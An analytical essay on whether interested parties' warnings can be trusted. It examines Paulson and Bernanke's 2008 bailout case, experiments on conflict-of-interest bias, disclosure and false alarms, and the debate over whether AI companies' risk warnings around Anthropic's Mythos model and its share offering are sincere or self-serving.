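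Their figures also weaken the claim that ordinary businesses had lost access to credit. Loans for working capital and general corporate purposes fell by only 14% in the last quarter of 2008. Nearly three-quarters of the total drop in lending in that period was in loans for buyouts and mergers, which companies can postpone. New lending had been falling for more than a year before Lehman failed, so the panic can't explain all of the decline since 2007.

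Paulson was therefore right that new credit was drying up, but neither he nor anyone else had shown it when Congress voted. A later blog post, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, unfairly asked whether the Minneapolis paper was "the most totally clueless macroeconomics paper ever". The three economists drew the wrong conclusion from the totals, but they had asked for the evidence that officials should have offered in September, and other researchers then found it.

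### Did the alarm feed the panic?

John Taylor, a Stanford economist and former senior Treasury official, argued in early 2009 that the government had caused much of the panic it warned about. His evidence was the gap between two interest rates, LIBOR and OIS. LIBOR is what banks say they must pay to borrow from each other for a few weeks or months, and OIS reflects what people expect overnight rates to be over the same period. A wide gap means that banks are afraid other banks will fail. Taylor found that the gap grew only moderately after Lehman's bankruptcy and surged after Paulson and Bernanke testified in the Senate on 23 September. In his view, investors panicked because they saw that officials were terrified and that their plan was less than three pages long.

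This could well happen. In the earlier example, a lender leaves when he sees a 0.25% chance of failure. Officials who can inspect a bank's books could easily convince him that the risk is that high by sounding frightened.

The timing supports Taylor less clearly than he suggests. SIGTARP reports the one-month version of the gap in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). It jumped from 54 to 142 in mid-September, after Lehman failed and the government rescued AIG, and reached a record 341 on 13 October. About 30% of the rise came before the testimony. The rest came over three weeks in which much else went wrong. Regulators closed Washington Mutual, the largest deposit-taking institution ever to fail in the United States; Wachovia, another big bank, had to find a buyer; several European governments rescued banks; and the House voted the plan down.

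Share prices are also hard to reconcile with Taylor's argument. They rose strongly on 18 and 19 September, as news of a rescue spread, and plunged when the House rejected it. If investors had mainly feared the government's plan, its defeat should have reassured them. Taylor could reply that the defeat made policy even less predictable, and that the confusion hurt markets. He is persuasive on this narrower point. Paulson could not have asked for $700 billion without explaining why, but he could have presented a plan that answered obvious questions, such as what price the Treasury would pay for assets nobody could value.

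Taylor was not neutral, because he had spent years arguing that governments should follow predictable rules and had blamed the Federal Reserve's low interest rates for the housing boom. His account of the panic fits both views, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Who gained, and what it cost

The Treasury announced on 14 October that it would buy shares in nine large banks, and regulators guaranteed banks' new debts on the same day. In *Paulson's Gift*, Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago measured how markets revalued the largest banks. They estimated that the package raised the value of the banks' shares and debts by $130 billion and cost taxpayers $21 billion to $44 billion, because the government had paid more than its stakes and guarantees were worth. The main winners were people who had lent money to Citigroup and to the three former investment banks,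 Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Shareholders in JPMorgan Chase, a stronger bank, also lost money.

The gain exceeded the cost because the package made bankruptcies, which destroy value, less likely. Zingales had publicly opposed Paulson's original plan in September, which makes the finding of a net benefit more credible. But most of the benefit went to creditors who had been paid to take the risk of lending to banks.

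The terms were generous to the banks. Buffett's investment in Goldman earned 10% a year, while the Treasury accepted 5% for the first five years. One banker told SIGTARP that others at the signing meeting had called it "cheap money". A panel Congress set up to monitor the programme estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for stakes worth about $176 billion.

The banks eventually repaid more than they had received, but the programme as a whole had a net cost of $31 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's final assessment (CBO 2024).

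| | Paid out ($ billion) | Net cost to taxpayers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme of bank shares | 205 | −16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | −8 |
| AIG | 68 | 15 |
| Car industry | 80 | 12 |
| Investment partnerships | 19 | −3 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | 31 |
| **Whole programme** | **444** | **31** |

A minus sign means a gain. Banks and AIG together brought in $9 billion more than they cost. The largest loss came from foreclosure-prevention grants, which nobody had expected homeowners to repay. Paulson had correctly told Congress that losses should be much smaller than the sums the government paid out.

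But a later profit does not show that the price was fair. Someone who insures a wooden house for a dollar makes a profit if it doesn't burn down. CBO notes that the government took substantial risks and that the cost was near the low end of what people had thought possible. Phillip Swagel, the CBO director who signed the report, had helped draft the Treasury's emergency plan in April 2008. The White House budget office arrived at almost the same total, so his role in that plan is no reason to doubt the figure.

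Critics suspected that banks had bought the votes. In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that House members who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to support the rescue. The most conservative members responded less to both donors and constituents. Donations may have changed some votes, but the industry also gives to politicians who already agree with it, or who sit on financial committees and know the subject. Either way, the pattern shows how Congress reacted to the warning and is not evidence of whether the warning was true.

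### The nine "healthy" banks

When the Treasury announced the share purchases, Paulson described the first nine recipients as "healthy institutions" that were accepting the money for the good of the economy. He, Bernanke and the head of the deposit insurance agency also called them "healthy" in a joint statement. The nine received $125 billion in total.

In private, officials thought differently. Paulson later told SIGTARP that he had feared one of the nine might fail, and that he knew of no independent assessment of their condition. Bernanke said a few had been under stress. Merrill Lynch had lost money for several quarters and had already agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Within months, Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion.

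The officials had a reason beyond their own convenience for pressing all nine banks to accept the money together. If only weak banks had taken it, accepting would have marked a bank as weak and invited a run. Paulson's draft talking points warned that if a bank declined, its regulator would require it to take the money anyway. The executives met at 3:00 p.m., and all nine had signed by 6:25.

The inspector general accepted most of this. According to CBS News, he found that the government had generally acted properly but had been wrong to call all nine banks sound. The Washington Times (2009) quotes his conclusion that the programme "lost credibility" when lending at those banks did not increase and some proved unhealthy.

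This was a false reassurance from the same people who had raised the alarm three weeks earlier. Their private admissions were closer to the alarm than to the reassurance, which is further evidence that they had believed the alarm. But they were willing to mislead the public when they thought the truth would cause a run, and Bernanke had done much the same over Lehman. A sceptic in September could reasonably have asked whether they would also exaggerate to get a bill passed.

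### A real danger and a doubtful remedy

Paulson and Bernanke told Congress that the financial system was close to collapse and that buying $700 billion of bad mortgage assets was the way to save it. More than a hundred academic economists treated these as separate claims in an open letter that September. They agreed that the situation was serious and required bold action, but objected that Paulson's plan was unfair to taxpayers, too vague, and likely to weaken markets in the long run.

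The evidence for the first claim is strong, at least if it means that the financial system was in the middle of a run that the authorities had failed to stop. Lenders were pulling out and large firms were failing every few days. The officials do not seem to have exaggerated the economic danger either. The Federal Reserve's forecasts of unemployment in 2009 were too low, including those meant to represent extreme financial stress, and unemployment reached 10% that October despite the rescue. As with Y2K, it is hard to establish how much worse things would have been without any rescue.

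Paulson soon gave up on the second claim. In September, when senators suggested buying shares in banks, he had told them this was a remedy for failing institutions. Within two weeks of the law's passage he was buying shares, because buying mortgage assets would take too long. SIGTARP reports that Bernanke thought the asset purchases might have taken months. Two bankers also doubted that $700 billion would have been enough. Paulson could switch only because Congress had widened the bill to let him buy, besides mortgages, "any other financial instrument" that he and Bernanke considered necessary.

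Investors apparently had little faith in the original plan. The Dow fell 18% in the week after the law passed, and the gap between interest rates kept growing until the day before the new plan. Then conditions began to improve. Ivashina and Scharfstein point out that business loans on banks' books stopped rising just after 14 October, as companies became less anxious to draw on their credit lines. But the authorities had announced debt guarantees, purchases of bank shares and details of a scheme to buy commercial paper all on the same day, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from TARP money.

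The bailout's terms are a separate question. Zingales had proposed making banks' lenders accept shares in place of some of what the banks owed them, which would have put the cost on people who had chosen the risk. Paulson's defenders could answer that forcing losses on some lenders during a run would have made the others pull their money out faster. That is a serious objection to Zingales's plan, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury accepted half of Buffett's 10% rate. A better explanation is that officials wanted strong banks to join willingly, so that taking the money would not identify the weak ones, and a strong bank would have resisted paying 10% for money it did not need. If so, taxpayers gave up some of their return to make the description of the banks as "healthy" believable.

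## What experiments show about interested advice and false alarms

Paulson's and Bernanke's private admissions suggest that they believed their warning, but most of the other cases left no such evidence. Even in Paulson's case, nobody can know what he would have said in September 2008 if he had never run Goldman Sachs. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by deciding who has a stake and comparing people's judgements. Their results suggest that a warner's sincerity matters less than it seems, because taking a side can change what people honestly believe.

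### How taking a side changes a judgement

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments on self-serving bias that they had run with colleagues. Pairs of students read the same file about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Delay cost them both money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied.

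In one version, half of 94 pairs learned their roles before reading the file and half learned them afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others, and their guesses about the judge's decision were further apart. Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, so the stake seems to have distorted people's judgment mainly while they were weighing the evidence. This is a reason to give extra weight to warnings made before the warner had anything to gain.

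Making students list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating reduced the bias, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. But Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias among experienced negotiators in a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people could drop a bias when paid to. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first made recommendations that the buyer and seller both saw. Each adviser then privately gave the experimenters their own estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

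The professors had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million that would remain even if the professors' figure was wrong. The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them, but they underestimated by how much. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.9 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the professors' figure (the paper's text gives $2.9 million). Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by only $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

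Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of more work. The form of payment made no clear difference to their private valuations. With 56 advisers in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment, but it shows that people can become biased without any financial reason. A second experiment, with another 112 people and only flat fees, again found a large gap between the two sides. In that experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were.

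Professionals showed a smaller bias. Moore and his co-authors gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. These auditors were probably on their guard, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

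*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) helps to explain how this happens to people with professional standards. It argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process it calls "moral seduction".

A biodefence expert with a government contract could therefore be sincere and still give a badly skewed estimate. Even his private letters might contain the same skewed figure, as the advisers' private valuations did. But the experiments can't show that any particular expert was biased. The experimenters assigned the roles, whereas many real experts choose their work because they already believe in the danger.

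### When advisers admit their interest

A common remedy is to make advisers disclose what they stand to gain, so that listeners can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave listeners worse off. In the experiment, which Daylian Cain's doctoral thesis describes in detail, 147 students played advisers or listeners and estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Listeners saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, but had an adviser's written suggestion. Listeners earned more the closer their estimates came to the true value.

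Some advisers also earned more when their listener guessed accurately. Others earned more when the listener guessed too high, and the experimenters told only some listeners about this. All the advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The jars held an average of $18.16.

| Average ($) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, listener not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, listener told |
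|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Listener's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Disclosing the payment raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Listeners who knew about the payment moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestion than those who didn't, and that difference could have been chance. Their errors were about 30% larger.

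Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may have exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning made it fair to exaggerate, which he calls moral licensing. Either way, disclosure makes past experience a poor guide to how much to subtract. Advisers' recommendations exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 when their interest was secret and by $7.10 when it was public. A listener who subtracted $3.32 after a disclosure would still have been left with $3.78 of exaggeration.

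These advisers mostly knew their advice was biased. Their private estimates barely differed from those of advisers with no conflict of interest, unlike the valuations in the company experiment.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tended to undervalue the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion was sometimes close to the true value by accident, and a listener who sensibly discounted it ended up further away. This is also why the average guess in the last column is almost exactly right, although the individual guesses were further out. Because of this flaw, he and his colleagues ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the prices of real houses. Listeners had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for four rounds. They discounted the advice significantly more when they knew of a conflict, but Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings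 in a similar way to the coin experiment.

A number may still influence people who know it comes from a biased source. Cain describes another experiment, with 112 students, in which he and Moore asked about quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Students' answers moved strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A newspaper reader who knew that McAfee sold antivirus software might likewise have thought five million infections too many and still guessed one million.

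### Does disclosure usually backfire?

Cain and his co-authors did not claim that disclosure always does harm, and *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* in Decision Science News quotes their caveat. Later experiments have produced conflicting results. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some researchers think feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. That is a fair point about fields such as medicine, where much of the bias is probably unintentional, but Cain was defending a result that had built his reputation.

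Actual disclosure laws have also had mixed effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), by the economists Cary Deck and Dustin Tracy, reviews studies of rules that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts adopted such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A fall in both is hard to interpret, since patients may have lost useful as well as unnecessary treatment. A 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment, but companies began paying larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, they fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

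Deck and Tracy also ran their own coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Such competition is weak when someone raises a technical alarm. A patient can leave a doctor whose advice turned out badly, but a government that hears a single warning about a danger has no earlier results by which to judge the adviser.

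Some of the harm from disclosing a conflict of interest probably doesn't carry over to public alarms. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice. A patient may follow advice to avoid implying that her doctor is corrupt, but a newspaper reader can ignore an expert without offending anyone.

These findings suggest that listeners should respond to a disclosed interest by getting a second estimate, because they are bad at correcting the first one in their heads. The findings don't justify keeping interests secret.

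### What a false alarm does to the next warning

Exaggerating a warning to get others to act might be excusable if it only wasted some money, but it is much harder to excuse if false alarms make people ignore later warnings that are true. Most research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns weather, especially tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that false alarms had a large effect on casualties in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and allowed for other influences on the number of victims. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They also concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives overall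 by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

These figures come from casualty records, which don't show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, observed people's decisions directly. Several hundred students played the manager of a company that salted roads. On each of 60 nights, they could pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20% ($1,000 ÷ $5,000). A computer advised most of the students, using a threshold that varied by group. The road froze on 18 of the nights.

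| Computer advised salting when the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Even the best threshold, 20%, produced false alarms almost two-thirds of the time. A sound policy can therefore produce frequent false alarms when a missed danger does much more harm than a precaution.

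Students with the 10% threshold followed the advice less and trusted it less than those with the 20% threshold. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling this the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a significant cry wolf effect in weather decisions, though a moderate one. But the 10% threshold also gave worse advice, since paying $1,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $5,000 is a bad bargain. Some students may have noticed this as well as the false alarms. Reducing false alarms below 64% did not make students follow the advice more, and those with the 40% threshold, who had the fewest false alarms, followed it less. They had also seen the computer miss 11 of 18 freezes.

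Surveys of people in tornado-prone areas are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, note that much of the earlier research, on hurricanes and floods as well as tornadoes, had found no false alarm effect. They interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's record did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought they had experienced. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps those counties differed in some other way that affected behaviour.

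Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate for tornado warnings and whether people protected themselves. But the average rate in their sample was 87% to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. With so many counties near the maximum, an effect would have been hard to detect. On balance, false alarms probably weaken people's response to later warnings somewhat, but less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

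### From tornadoes to technical alarms

The findings about taking sides apply to technical alarms better than the findings about false alarms do. An expert can take a side on a danger that arises only once, and listeners have even less information for correcting his advice than the students, who could at least see the jar. The size of the bias may not be the same, because experiments in which students played for a few dollars can't show how much having a career or a company at stake would sway someone's judgement.

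The weather studies depend on repetition and quick feedback. The students saw 60 forecasts and learned each result at once, and a tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours. The closest thing to a technical example comes from Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that after the town's siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake, the mayor found that nobody else came to the evacuation site. This is only an anecdote, and it also involves one siren that people heard many times.

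Technical alarms such as those over Y2K and bioterrorism are seldom proved right or wrong as clearly as tornado warnings are, and they come from different people. One agency issues every American tornado warning, so people can hold its past mistakes against it. These studies can't show whether someone who felt misled by an antivirus salesman in 1992 would trust a programmer less in 1999. A technical false alarm could also cause far more resentment, because a family that shelters needlessly loses an hour, while a company might have spent millions on Y2K.

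The road-salting experiment may still help people who have to warn about a rare danger. Students who saw the chance of freezing next to the advice made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more and followed the advice more often. When a warning includes a probability, people know in advance that the danger may not materialise. Anderson told his Cambridge colleagues that there was a 5% chance of serious national disruption from Y2K, so they had reason to expect a quiet New Year. But one quiet New Year could hardly prove his estimate wrong, so a forecaster with a stake could inflate a small probability with little risk of being found out.

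## How the precedents bear on AI developers' warnings

Warnings now coming from AI company employees are just as hard to check. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Prospect. Suppose he had said exactly 10% and a sceptic had said 1%. If humanity survived the decade, Hubinger would have given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%, so it would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics were asking whether such warnings helped the sale.

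### From GPT-2 to the share offering

OpenAI faced similar suspicion over GPT-2, a program it announced in 2019 that could continue almost any passage of text. It first published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, with the full one that November. In Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?*, the analyst Richard Windsor points out that OpenAI released the model anyway and the world did not end. He thinks the talk of danger probably helped the company raise money. But OpenAI had warned about fake news and spam, so the world's survival is weak evidence against its warning.

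Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI in those years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Amodei constantly insisted that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. It claimed Mythos had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair the weaknesses first. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

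Windsor guessed that Mythos was simply unfinished and predicted that Anthropic would declare it safe just before the company next needed money. In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had filed preliminary papers for a share offering. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both had also called for a global slowdown and released new flagship models within the same fortnight. Daily Sabah reports that both companies were releasing models every four to six weeks, so a random fortnight would include a new Anthropic model between a third and a half of the time, which makes the timing less suspicious than it looks.

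The June proposals were conditional. Anthropic suggested a worldwide system for pausing work on the most capable models, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary".

The calls became more urgent in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days Amodei called on developers to slow down because AI was advancing faster than the means of controlling it. Oh reports in *Can the world really control AI before it’s too late?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed with him. The Trump administration objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Beijing called the idea a Cold War-style attempt to keep America ahead.

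When Anthropic went public on 19 November, it had far more money at stake than anyone who raised the earlier alarms. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (Infobae, 2026) puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier.

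### What the critics allege

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings work as advertising. He says investors who are paying for the most powerful technology in history want to hear how powerful it is. If AI could end civilisation, it could surely also do routine work such as answering customers' emails. He adds that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so he isn't accusing anyone of lying.

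Serazio's own research fits this only partly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promise efficiency and help with chores such as organising a book club. The companies apparently don't expect fear to attract ordinary customers, though it may still attract investors. Serazio has a small stake of his own, because he studies how companies market technology and mentions his latest book in the article.

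Gary Marcus, an academic and a prominent critic of AI hype, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was* that Anthropic had tested Mythos with some security protections switched off, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than earlier models. He felt that people had "to a certain degree" been played. In June he told Daily Sabah that the companies' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Marcus doesn't say the danger is imaginary, and he thought the Mythos demonstration proved that regulation was overdue. But he has built his reputation on arguing that AI falls short of its makers' claims, so a real breakthrough would have damaged that reputation.

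David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, collects his remarks since May 2025. Sacks has called job losses and uncontrollable AI "legitimate things to worry about", but says Anthropic exaggerates them for its own purposes. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He said the AI version would really be a government agency, and that companies would have to queue for its approval before releasing a model.

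Rules like these could help a large company because a fixed cost takes up a smaller share of its revenue. Suppose official testing cost $50 million for each model. That would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that took in $100 million over the same period. The start-up might give up, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, makes a related point about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These threaten Anthropic's business because it charges for access to its own models, so it would gain if governments came to see open-weight models as too dangerous.

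Sacks has interests too. He invests in technology companies, and start-up investors lose money if only large firms can afford to follow the rules. In 2025 he was also defending his administration's policy of building AI quickly. Daily Sabah reports that Yann LeCun, a French researcher who helped invent modern AI, has made similar arguments about regulatory capture. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. He may be right, but strict rules on AI could cost his company money.

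Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that are too weak. The day before its shares began trading, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The Center for AI Safety, a charity that signed it, describes in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the charity also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Some signatories, including a co-founder of the rival company xAI, had commercial reasons to attack Anthropic, but others, such as the economist Oliver Hart, had no obvious commercial reason.

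Sacks and the signatories could both be right. Like Yandle's bootleggers, an AI company might support the rules that hurt its competitors and resist those that hurt itself. To test this, someone would have to compare, clause by clause, what Anthropic asked for in the bills with what each clause would cost it and its rivals, which a general accusation of fear-mongering doesn't do.

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that job losses, surveillance and concentrated power are already here. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology ungoverned. These concerns would be a good reason to pay attention to other harms as well, but they are not evidence about how likely extinction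 is.

### The replies

Alexander answered these charges in October 2026. He considers all the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Of the three scientists usually credited with modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, the first two have campaigned about the danger since 2023. Alexander also lists people who gave up or risked money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise it.

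This is good evidence that people can reach the belief without sharing a company's stake in it, though not quite as strong as Alexander suggests. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio belonged to a major AI company, but also that Hinton quit a job at Google to speak out. The survey can't show that outsiders are just as worried as insiders unless someone compares the two groups. Researchers who fear AI may also have been more eager to answer it.

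His second reason is that the leaders said the same things before they had anything to sell. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014.

There is also some private evidence that Amodei was worrying about competition between laboratories years before the September essay, in a setting where it brought him no publicity. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. He recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company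 could raise money and win, which suggests that at least one of Amodei's colleagues cared more about winning.

These early statements make it very unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell shares. They don't rule out self-interest in later claims, such as how dangerous Mythos was or how soon disaster might strike, or in the proposed remedies. Altman wrote in 2015 that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He probably meant it, but anyone who runs an AI company is likely to count their own company among those that regulation should speed up.

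Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". That depends on whether warnings raise or lower a company's value, and the evidence is mixed. Oh reports that shares in chipmakers fell in September because investors feared delays to new data centres. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno criticised Amodei's "alarmist approach" shortly before the share offering. A company that depends on political goodwill would not seek that kind of attention. On the other hand, investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in a company whose prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though with revenue up fourteenfold, they might have bought the shares regardless of the warning.

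The risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of whether the company believes its own warnings. As Direct Message News explains, securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, and Anthropic's list of risks ran to more than 90 pages. A firm that didn't believe in the danger might still have mentioned it to avoid a lawsuit. A more telling passage of the prospectus, reported by Mint, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Anthropic's Claude model helps build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*, complains that the company advertises as a competitive advantage the same self-improvement that its leaders call dangerous.

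Alexander isn't neutral. He has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous, and he helped Kokotajlo, one of his examples, write a widely read forecast of how it might go wrong.

David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, accepts that the people giving the warnings are sincere but still doesn't trust them. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, and that its members have talked one another into extreme beliefs. He regards the publicity the companies get from the warnings as a by-product. He also expects Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety soon, which would make his sacrifice smaller than it looks.

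Karpf's point about the community matters because agreement adds little evidence when people share the same reasoning. If he is right, a dozen former employees who all learned to think about AI from the same websites are closer to one witness than to twelve. This argument is much harder to use against Hinton and Bengio, who were famous scientists long before they spoke out, or against more than half of the respondents to a large survey. Karpf also says the warners don't want governments to intervene, but Altman called for regulation in 2015, and Sacks complains that Amodei wants an approval agency.

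### Michelangelo: which claims outsiders can check

In February 1992 hardly anyone could check the claim that the Michelangelo virus had infected five million computers. Anthropic's claims about Mythos were easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model within weeks of the announcement, and other researchers could at least examine the weaknesses that Anthropic had described.

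The early checks were hard to interpret. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Mythos scored 83.1% on a standard cybersecurity test, up from its predecessor's 66.6%, and calls this solid but incremental progress. The same scores also mean that Mythos left only about half as much of the test unsolved as its predecessor did. Newport adds that when the researcher Stanislav Fort gave eight cheap existing models the code for one of Anthropic's most publicised discoveries, all eight found the fault. A commenter on the article objected that Fort's company, Aisle, had shown the models the faulty section directly, often with hints. Mythos had to find such faults in a whole program. Aisle itself had called its result an upper bound on what the cheap models could do alone.

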